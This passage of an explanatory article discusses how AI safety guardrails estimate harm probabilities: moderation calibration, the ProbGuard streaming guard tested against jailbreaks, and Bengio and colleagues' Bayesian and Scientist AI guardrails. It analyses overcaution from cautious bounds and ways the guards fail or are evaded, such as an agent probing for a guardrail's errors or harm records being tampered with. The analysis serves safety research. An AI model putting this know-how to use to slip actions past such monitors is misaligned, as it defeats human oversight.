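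| DynaBench | 41% | 76% | 85.4% | 82.3% |

For every 1,000 cases, the baseline would send 580 to 660 to reviewers instead of the planned 200. Pham and colleagues conclude that the calibration loss makes confidence scores more useful on new formats, and the loss did keep the workload much closer to the plan. The baseline decided fewer and probably easier cases, so its higher F1 doesn't show that it was the better guard. When both guards decided every case, their F1 scores were within about 2 points of each other on all three benchmarks.

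Operators can measure the share of automatic decisions without labels, unlike the false-positive rate. An operator using the baseline would soon notice the extra reviews and could lower the cutoff until the guard again decided 80% of cases.

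## ProbGuard and Scientist AI: estimating the probability of a defined event

Changing the threshold or recalibrating the scores can improve an operator's decisions, but the score still refers to the same event, usually an annotator putting the content in a category. Some researchers have instead started by defining an event, such as a chatbot giving an unsafe answer or somebody coming to harm, and then designed a system to estimate its probability.

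### One question, three events

OpenAI's moderation guide lists "how to shoplift" as an example of a phrase that fits the illicit category, which covers advice or instruction on how to commit illicit acts. The phrase contains no advice. A user who sends it to a chatbot may get a refusal, or get a full answer and never steal anything.

Suppose a chatbot receives 100,000 messages that ask this question. The table shows three events that somebody might call harm, with invented numbers.

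| Event | Times it happens | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Policy violation: raters put the user's message in the illicit category | 97,000 | 0.97 |
| Unsafe response: a judge reads the chatbot's full reply and calls it unsafe | 4,000 | 0.04 |
| Extra theft: within 30 days, the user commits a theft that would not have happened if the chatbot had withheld its answer | 2 | 0.00002 |

All three estimates are calibrated, because each matches how often its event happens, but the largest is almost 50,000 times the smallest. An operator who put 0.97 into the cost rule and set the cost of a miss equal to the cost of a theft would overstate the expected loss from answering by that factor. Recalibrating on more raters' labels wouldn't help, because it could only improve the 0.97 as an estimate of what raters say.

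The three probabilities also respond to different changes. Training the chatbot to refuse makes unsafe responses rarer but doesn't change how raters label the question. If a search engine turns up the same advice in seconds, the chatbot can answer every time and still cause hardly any extra thefts.

OpenAI's service can score a chatbot's reply along with the user's message. According to the guide, even a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content. When a chatbot streams its reply, the scores arrive only after the reply is complete.

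### Finishing the same reply sixteen times

The guard model in *ProbGuard*, which appeared in August 2026, estimates the probability of an unsafe response while the chatbot is still writing. A reply that begins "Here's what you should know about shoplifting" could go on to explain how to hide goods or what the penalties are. A label of "safe" or "unsafe" can't express that, so the guard's target is a probability:

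C = P(the judge calls the full response unsafe | the prompt and the reply so far)

To estimate C for a training example, the researchers stop a chatbot after a few tokens and have it finish the reply 16 times, choosing words at random according to its own probabilities. Each version can run to 512 tokens. A judge model labels each one 1 for unsafe or 0 for safe, and the target is the average:

C ≈ (J₁ + J₂ + … + J₁₆) / 16

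If the judge labels 4 of the 16 unsafe, the target is 0.25. Each example therefore has its own frequency. Ordinary training data has only one label per text, so a frequency can be measured only across many texts that share a score.

Sixteen completions give a rough estimate. If the true risk is 1%, all 16 will be safe 85% of the time, so the training target will be 0. The researchers compared estimates from 16 completions with estimates from 128. The typical difference was 0.07, and 3.6% of examples switched between safe and unsafe. These errors partly cancel in training because the guard learns from many similar examples.

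At each step, the guard also receives the chatbot's 50 most likely next tokens and their probabilities. If the chatbot began its reply with "Here" but had given "Sorry" a 45% chance, the text alone would not show how close it came to refusing. ProbGuard converts each candidate token into an embedding and averages the embeddings, weighted by probability. It doesn't use the chatbot's internal activations, so the same guard can work with different chatbots.

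### How close the forecasts came

The researchers trained ProbGuard on 3,000 harmful prompts and tested it on 1,000 others from each of three data sets, with replies from three open chatbots. The table gives the ECE after the first ten tokens of the reply, averaged over the data sets. Qwen3Guard-Stream is built to monitor replies as a chatbot writes them.

| Guard | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
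|---|---|---|---|
| ProbGuard | 0.035 | 0.058 | 0.018 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 0.146 | 0.215 | 0.033 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.343 | 0.289 | 0.321 |

ProbGuard's average ECE was 72% lower than that of Qwen3Guard-Stream, the best of the 13 other methods. ProbGuard had the lowest Brier score in all nine combinations of chatbot and data set, but in one of them a method called ShieldHead had a slightly lower ECE, 0.094 against 0.099. The abstract of *ProbGuard* reports the best calibration in all nine, which is true by Brier score but not by ECE.

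The comparison disadvantages the other guards more than it appears to. Llama Guard 3 learned to classify the conversation it is given, but this test compares its score with how often the chatbot's reply turns out unsafe. Because the prompts are harmful and the chatbots often refuse them, even a guard whose scores exactly matched the frequency of policy violations would do badly here.

ProbGuard's average Brier score of 0.029 can't be compared directly with the scores of guards tested on yes-or-no labels, which run much higher even when the forecasts are just as good. ProbGuard's score is based on squared differences between its forecasts and the fractions obtained from 16 completions. If the event occurs in 8 of the 16, a forecast of 0.5 has a squared difference of 0 from that fraction but 0.25 from any single outcome, which is scored as 0 or 1.

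Most of the gain seems to come from the new target rather than the extra input. When the researchers gave the guard only the tokens that the chatbot had written, and trained it on the same frequencies, its ECE on one data set was 0.018 for Qwen and 0.006 for Gemma, compared with 0.025 and 0.007 with the full token probabilities. The full probabilities did help with Llama, where the ECE fell from 0.041 to 0.028. So a developer who can't get token probabilities from a chatbot could still use the method.

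The researchers tested the guard by letting it stop Qwen's replies after ten tokens during six kinds of jailbreak. The attacks succeeded 0.75% of the time on average, compared with 2.42% with Llama Guard 3 and about 46% with no guard. They chose the thresholds on one of the data sets used for the calibration test. The results don't include how often the guard stopped replies to harmless requests, which matters most to an operator whose users rarely ask for anything dangerous.

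### What the judge's verdict leaves out

ProbGuard forecasts the verdicts of one particular judge, CalibEval, which the researchers trained because commercial moderation services would have been too slow and expensive. On replies that people had already labelled, CalibEval flagged 94.4% of the unsafe ones and 5.8% of the safe ones. Suppose those rates hold for every prompt. If a share c of the possible replies is truly unsafe, the judge will flag

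0.058 + 0.886 × c

of them. With no unsafe replies at all, that is 5.8%, and with 1% unsafe replies, it is 6.7%. A perfect forecast of the judge's verdicts would therefore be far too high for a chatbot that almost never gives an unsafe reply. The false-alarm rate probably varies from prompt to prompt, so subtracting a constant wouldn't fix it.

GPT-5 flagged 41% of the replies that the data set's annotators had called safe, and two other large models used as judges flagged 39% and 49%. An unsafe response according to GPT-5 is a different and more common event than an unsafe response according to CalibEval. The researchers used CalibEval to produce the training targets and GPT-5 to determine which attacks had succeeded.

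The verdict also doesn't measure severity, since a tip about shoplifting and a recipe for nerve gas both count as a 1. It misses dangerous passages that begin after the 512th token, as well as harmless-looking replies that together add up to a plan. The judge also has no information about what the user does next. However, the forecasts are easy to check because anybody with the chatbot and the judge can generate and score another hundred replies, which isn't possible for a forecast of extra thefts.

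### Averaging over theories

To predict an extra theft, a system needs beliefs about people and shops as well as text. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) describe how such beliefs could produce a probability of harm, and under what conditions an AI system could use that probability to reject dangerous actions.

They represent harm as a variable H, which is 1 if the harmful event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A theory τ is a complete probability model of the data, which also gives a probability of harm for any action x. Nobody knows which theory is true, so the system computes a posterior over theories from the data D, much as Vidgen and colleagues did over recalibration curves:

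P(τ | D) ∝ P(τ) × P(D | τ)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The overall probability of harm is the average over theories, each weighted by its posterior probability:

P(H = 1 | x, D) = Σ P(τ | D) × P(H = 1 | x, τ, D)

Suppose a long conversation ends with someone asking how to shoplift, and three theories fit what the person has said so far. The harm event is again an extra theft within 30 days.

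| Theory about the user | Posterior weight | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a crime story | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| Short of money and curious | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| Determined to steal, and lacking only a method | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.090 |

The products add up to 0.111. If the weights and the harm probabilities are right, about 11% of conversations like this one will lead to an extra theft. That is far above the average probability of 0.00002 for everyone who sends the question, because the conversation adds information about this user. More than four fifths of the 0.111 comes from the least likely theory.

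### The cautious bound

Averaging the theories' harm probabilities can hide a disaster that only a minority of them predict. Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. If that member is in the minority, a vote may approve a harmful action. Using the highest harm probability any member gives would avoid this, but it could let a theory that fits the data very poorly set the estimate. The problem is deciding which theories are plausible enough to count.

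One of their rules multiplies each theory's posterior weight by its harm probability, picks the theory with the largest product, and uses that theory's harm probability as the cautious value. In the example, the largest product is 0.090, so the value is 0.9. They prove that this value is eventually at least as high as the true theory's harm probability if the prior gave the true theory some weight and the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. This can take many observations, and the value can be too low until then. If the third theory's weight were only 0.01, its product would be 0.009, and the rule would select the second theory and return 0.05, even if the user was determined to steal.

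An AI agent's observations aren't independent, because its actions affect what it observes. The method for this case ranks the theories from most to least likely. It keeps each theory whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. The cautious value is the highest harm probability among the theories kept. In the example, the fractions are 0.6/0.6 = 1, 0.3/0.9 = 0.33 and 0.1/1 = 0.1.

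| α | Theories kept | Cautious value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or less | All three | 0.9 |
| Above 0.1, up to 0.33 | The crime writer and the curious user | 0.05 |
| Above 0.33 | The crime writer | 0.01 |

With a large α, the supposedly cautious value is lower than the plain average of 0.111.

The choice of α depends on how far the true theory's weight can fall through bad luck. Bengio and colleagues use a standard result to show that the chance of it ever dropping below δ times its prior is at most δ. Suppose each of the three theories began with a prior of 1/3. With δ = 0.05, there is at most a 5% chance that the true theory's weight ever drops below 0.05/3, or about 0.017. If α is below this threshold, any theory whose weight is above it passes the test, since the total weight can't exceed 1. There is then at least a 95% chance that the cautious value is at least the true theory's harm probability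 at every step.

With a million equally likely theories, the same guarantee requires an α below 0.00000005. An α that small could admit a far-fetched theory under which almost any action is harmful. Bengio and colleagues list the resulting overcaution first among their open problems, and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might reduce it.

The cautious value of 0.9 isn't a calibrated probability, and isn't meant to be. If the posterior is right, 11% of such conversations end in an extra theft, not 90%. Under the cost rule, the average of 0.111 justifies withholding the answer when a miss is at least eight times as bad as a false alarm, while 0.9 would justify it even if a miss were only a ninth as bad. Such caution makes sense to guard against an error in the posterior weights, but it means withholding more answers.

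### Ten levers, one of them likely to explode

Bengio and colleagues tested these ideas in a small simulated game. An agent repeatedly chooses one of ten levers, whose rewards vary randomly around an average specific to each lever. A hidden string of ten bits determines all the averages, so there are 1,024 possible theories, and the agent learns about every lever from each reward. If a reward exceeds a set limit, the machine explodes and the game ends. Otherwise the game lasts 25 rounds. The levers with the highest average rewards are also the most dangerous, which imitates a conflict between profit and safety.

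The guardrails rejected any lever whose estimated chance of an explosion was above a cutoff. Over 10,000 games at each setting, the results were roughly as follows:

| Source of the estimate | Result |
|---|---|
| The true theory, which a real guardrail wouldn't have | Almost no explosions at strict cutoffs, many at a cutoff of 0.1 |
| The posterior average | No explosions at strict cutoffs, frequent ones at looser cutoffs, and generally less reward than with the true theory |
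| The cautious bound with a small α | Few explosions, but almost every lever rejected and little reward |
| The cautious bound with an α near 1 | Few levers rejected and frequent explosions |

With a medium α, the cautious bound performed sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse than the plain average. The product rule rejected most levers, as the bound did with a small α.

The explosions in the first row could have happened even if the estimates were accurate. If an agent takes a 10% risk 25 times, the probability of at least one explosion is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. A guardrail that judges actions one at a time needs a much stricter cutoff if the agent will act many times.

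The guarantee was of little use in this game. Each theory has a prior of 1/1,024, so the proof guarantees nothing unless α is below about 0.001. At larger values of α, the bound still exceeded the true risk much more often than the proof guarantees, but mainly for fairly safe levers. For levers with a true risk of 50%, a large α usually made the estimate too low.

The game's setup also guaranteed that the posterior average would be calibrated. The experimenters drew the hidden bits from the same uniform distribution that the agent used as its prior, and 1,024 theories are few enough to calculate every weight exactly. Outside a simulation, nobody knows the true distribution to use as a prior, so calibration is not guaranteed.

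### Scientist AI's rule for withholding an answer

Scientist AI is a proposal to build a large system on these principles. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals, and that could serve as a guardrail by computing the probability of various harms from another AI's proposed action. LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio launched in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from donors, is developing it. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* says the system was still being built in November 2026, so there are no reliability diagrams to compare with those of guard models.

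*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account so far. Its predictor, Q, is a neural network trained to approximate a posterior over statements in ordinary language. The training data separates facts from claims made by a source, so the sentence "shoplifting tutorials are harmless", found on a website, is recorded as "this website said that shoplifting tutorials are harmless". Whether the tutorials are harmless is a separate statement, and the predictor must infer its probability from everything else it has learned. A moderation classifier estimates what a rater would say about a text, whereas the Scientist AI guardrail would estimate whether the harm will happen.

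Before the system releases an answer, the guardrail estimates the probability of the harm event H twice, once on the assumption that the system releases the answer and once on the assumption that it withholds it. It then compares the log-odds:

rise = logit Q(H | answer released) − logit Q(H | answer withheld)

Logit here means log-odds, and a negative rise counts as zero. If the rise reaches a set limit, the system withholds the answer. Both estimates treat the release as an intervention, something the system does to the world, and both use whatever information the system has about the conversation.

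Subtracting the second estimate limits the rule to harm that would not have happened without the chatbot's answer. If somebody has a 30% chance of shoplifting whether or not the chatbot answers, the rise is zero. A classifier that had learned to recognise likely thieves would still give that person a high score, even though refusing to answer would not lower the chance of theft.

The table uses invented probabilities. Its limit is 1, so the system withholds any answer that multiplies the odds of harm by about 2.7 or more.

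| Harm if withheld | Harm if released | Added probability | Rise in log-odds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.298% | 0.300% | 0.00002 | 0.007 | Release |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 0.00099 | 4.6 | Withhold |
| 30% | 40% | 0.10 | 0.44 | Release |

The first row could represent a typical person who asks how to shoplift. Releasing the third answer adds about 100 times as much probability of harm as releasing the second, yet the system withholds only the second. Log-odds measure change relative to the starting level, so the rule is most sensitive where harm is otherwise very unlikely. That suits catastrophes, whose probability should start close to zero. For common harms, the expected damage depends on the added probability, but no single limit can withhold the third answer and release the second. An operator would need separate limits for different harm events.

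The rule also assumes that withholding an answer is safe. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it needs a separate analysis where withholding an answer carries its own risks, as it might when somebody asks what to do about an overdose. They also acknowledge that many small rises can add up. A hundred answers that each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.05 would all pass a limit of 1, but if the rises add, together they multiply the odds by almost 150. The 2026 paper therefore sets a second limit for the whole deployment, but leaves open how to divide it among individual answers.

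### When the posterior is wrong

Bayesian posteriors, like classifier scores, can be miscalibrated. The statistician Philip Dawid showed in 1982 that a consistent Bayesian forecaster who keeps learning the outcomes must expect to be well calibrated in the long run. But that expectation comes from the forecaster's own prior, so a forecaster with a bad prior will be just as confident of being well calibrated.

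The shoplifting conversation shows how much the prior can matter. Suppose the three theories began with equal priors, and the data favoured them in the ratio 6 to 3 to 1, which gives weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the determined thief had started with a prior of 0.01, and the other two theories had shared the rest equally, that theory's weight after the same data would be about 0.002, and the average would fall from 0.111 to 0.025. Both averages follow from Bayes' theorem, but at most one of them can match how often such conversations lead to thefts. With more evidence, the two averages would eventually converge if the true theory is on the list. If it isn't, the weight will shift to whichever listed theories best predict the data.

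The data can also mislead. Bengio and colleagues consider two theories that differ only in whether H is 1 when harm has occurred or when somebody has recorded harm. As long as the records are accurate, both theories predict the same data, so no amount of data can favour the first. If the recording fails, the data will favour the wrong theory. Any system that learns about harm from moderators' reports has this problem, whether a Bayesian predictor or a small classifier. The remedy in the 2024 paper is to keep both theories among the plausible ones, by setting α small enough, and to treat tampering with the records as a harm in itself.

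A third source of error is approximation. Nobody can compute a posterior over all possible theories of the world, so a trained network has to estimate it, and the network can be overconfident for the same reasons as a guard model. The 2026 paper assumes that with enough training, the difference between the network's probability and the true posterior becomes small on nearly all questions that come up. For rare harms, that difference has to be extremely small. If the posterior probability is 0.001 and the network returns 0.00001, the difference is less than a thousandth, but the log-odds are wrong by 4.6, which was enough to decide the second row of the table.

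An agent that proposes actions can also search for the guardrail's errors. Suppose the guardrail badly underestimates the risk of 1% of harmful actions. If the errors are independent, an agent that tries 100 different harmful actions has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Calibration on a random sample of actions does not protect against this. Bengio and colleagues list it as an open problem.

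In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues accept most of this. They call a predictor honest if its answers depend only on its prior, its data and the kinds of theory it can represent, and not on what the answers might bring about, but they state that it can still be mistaken. They respond to the worry that the true theory may be missing by saying that their theories can use ordinary language, mathematics and computer code of any length, which is enough to express every known scientific model. They respond to the worry about approximation by saying that the predictor can improve a quick estimate by sampling relevant explanations and averaging over them, and that the system should use stricter limits and withhold more answers when the remaining error is large. Both replies are reasonable, but the second requires the system to estimate the rough size of its own error, which is itself a calibration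 problem.

### What the guarantee covers

The main theorem of the 2026 paper concerns a different danger from miscalibration, which is that training might accidentally produce a predictor that steers the world towards harm. It calls a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than the limit for the whole deployment. The theorem then states that

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

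R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with about the same training loss. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. Neither number can be computed in practice, but Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that C is modest because training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers.

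They imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge each of 100 users 100 times before severe harm resulted. If each error had a 1% chance and all were independent, the probability would be 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Errors in real classifiers are seldom independent, as OLMo's misses on BeaverTails illustrate. One false belief, such as that flattery never hurts anybody, could cause thousands of the 10,000 errors at once. They call the calculation illustrative and point out that the theorem doesn't assume independence. They also argue that a false belief that causes many errors should conflict with other evidence and raise the training loss, and that few of the possible false beliefs would happen to support a particular harm. They propose testing the claim that R is small by looking for dangerous predictors at the same level of loss. Finding many would show that the claim is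 false, though finding none wouldn't prove it.

The theorem does not cover an extra theft after a single answer. It covers only harms that need many coordinated errors or very large errors, and it excludes honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, as well as deliberate harmful use of an honest predictor. The guardrail might still withhold shoplifting advice from a likely thief, but the proof does not guarantee this. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) lists the same exclusions and adds larger AI agents built on top of the predictor.

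The theorem also judges whether a predictor is dangerous by the rise in log-odds under the ideal posterior, not by what actually happens. If the available data contains no evidence of a hazard, the posterior won't reflect it, and a system that causes that harm can still count as safe. Bengio and colleagues treat whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards as a separate question that their theorems don't settle.

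### Few outcomes to check against

An operator can't check a forecast that an answer will cause an extra theft the way a weather forecaster checks whether it rained, because nobody can observe what the same user would have done without the answer. The operator could instead compare groups, by answering a random half of the people who ask how to shoplift and refusing the other half. Suppose 0.300% of the first group and 0.298% of the second go on to steal, as in the first row of the table of releases. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, the operator would need about 117 million people in each group and a record of every theft.

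The difficulty is worse for catastrophes, because nobody would run the experiment and even one occurrence would be unacceptable. A guardrail could assign the same event a probability of one in a million or one in a billion for years without any result showing which estimate was more accurate.

One requirement in the 2026 paper partly gets around this. The causes of future events must also operate somewhere in the past data, so that the predictor can estimate a rare event from more common parts. For the extra theft, suppose that 2% of the people who ask are seriously considering stealing, that the chatbot's answer gives 5% of those a method they lacked, and that 2% of those go through with it because of the answer. The estimated probability is then 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.00002. Researchers could check the first two figures with interviews and a few thousand conversations, far fewer than the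 experiment would need. The third still depends on what people would have done otherwise. Errors also multiply, so if each figure is half its true value, the estimate is an eighth of what it should be.
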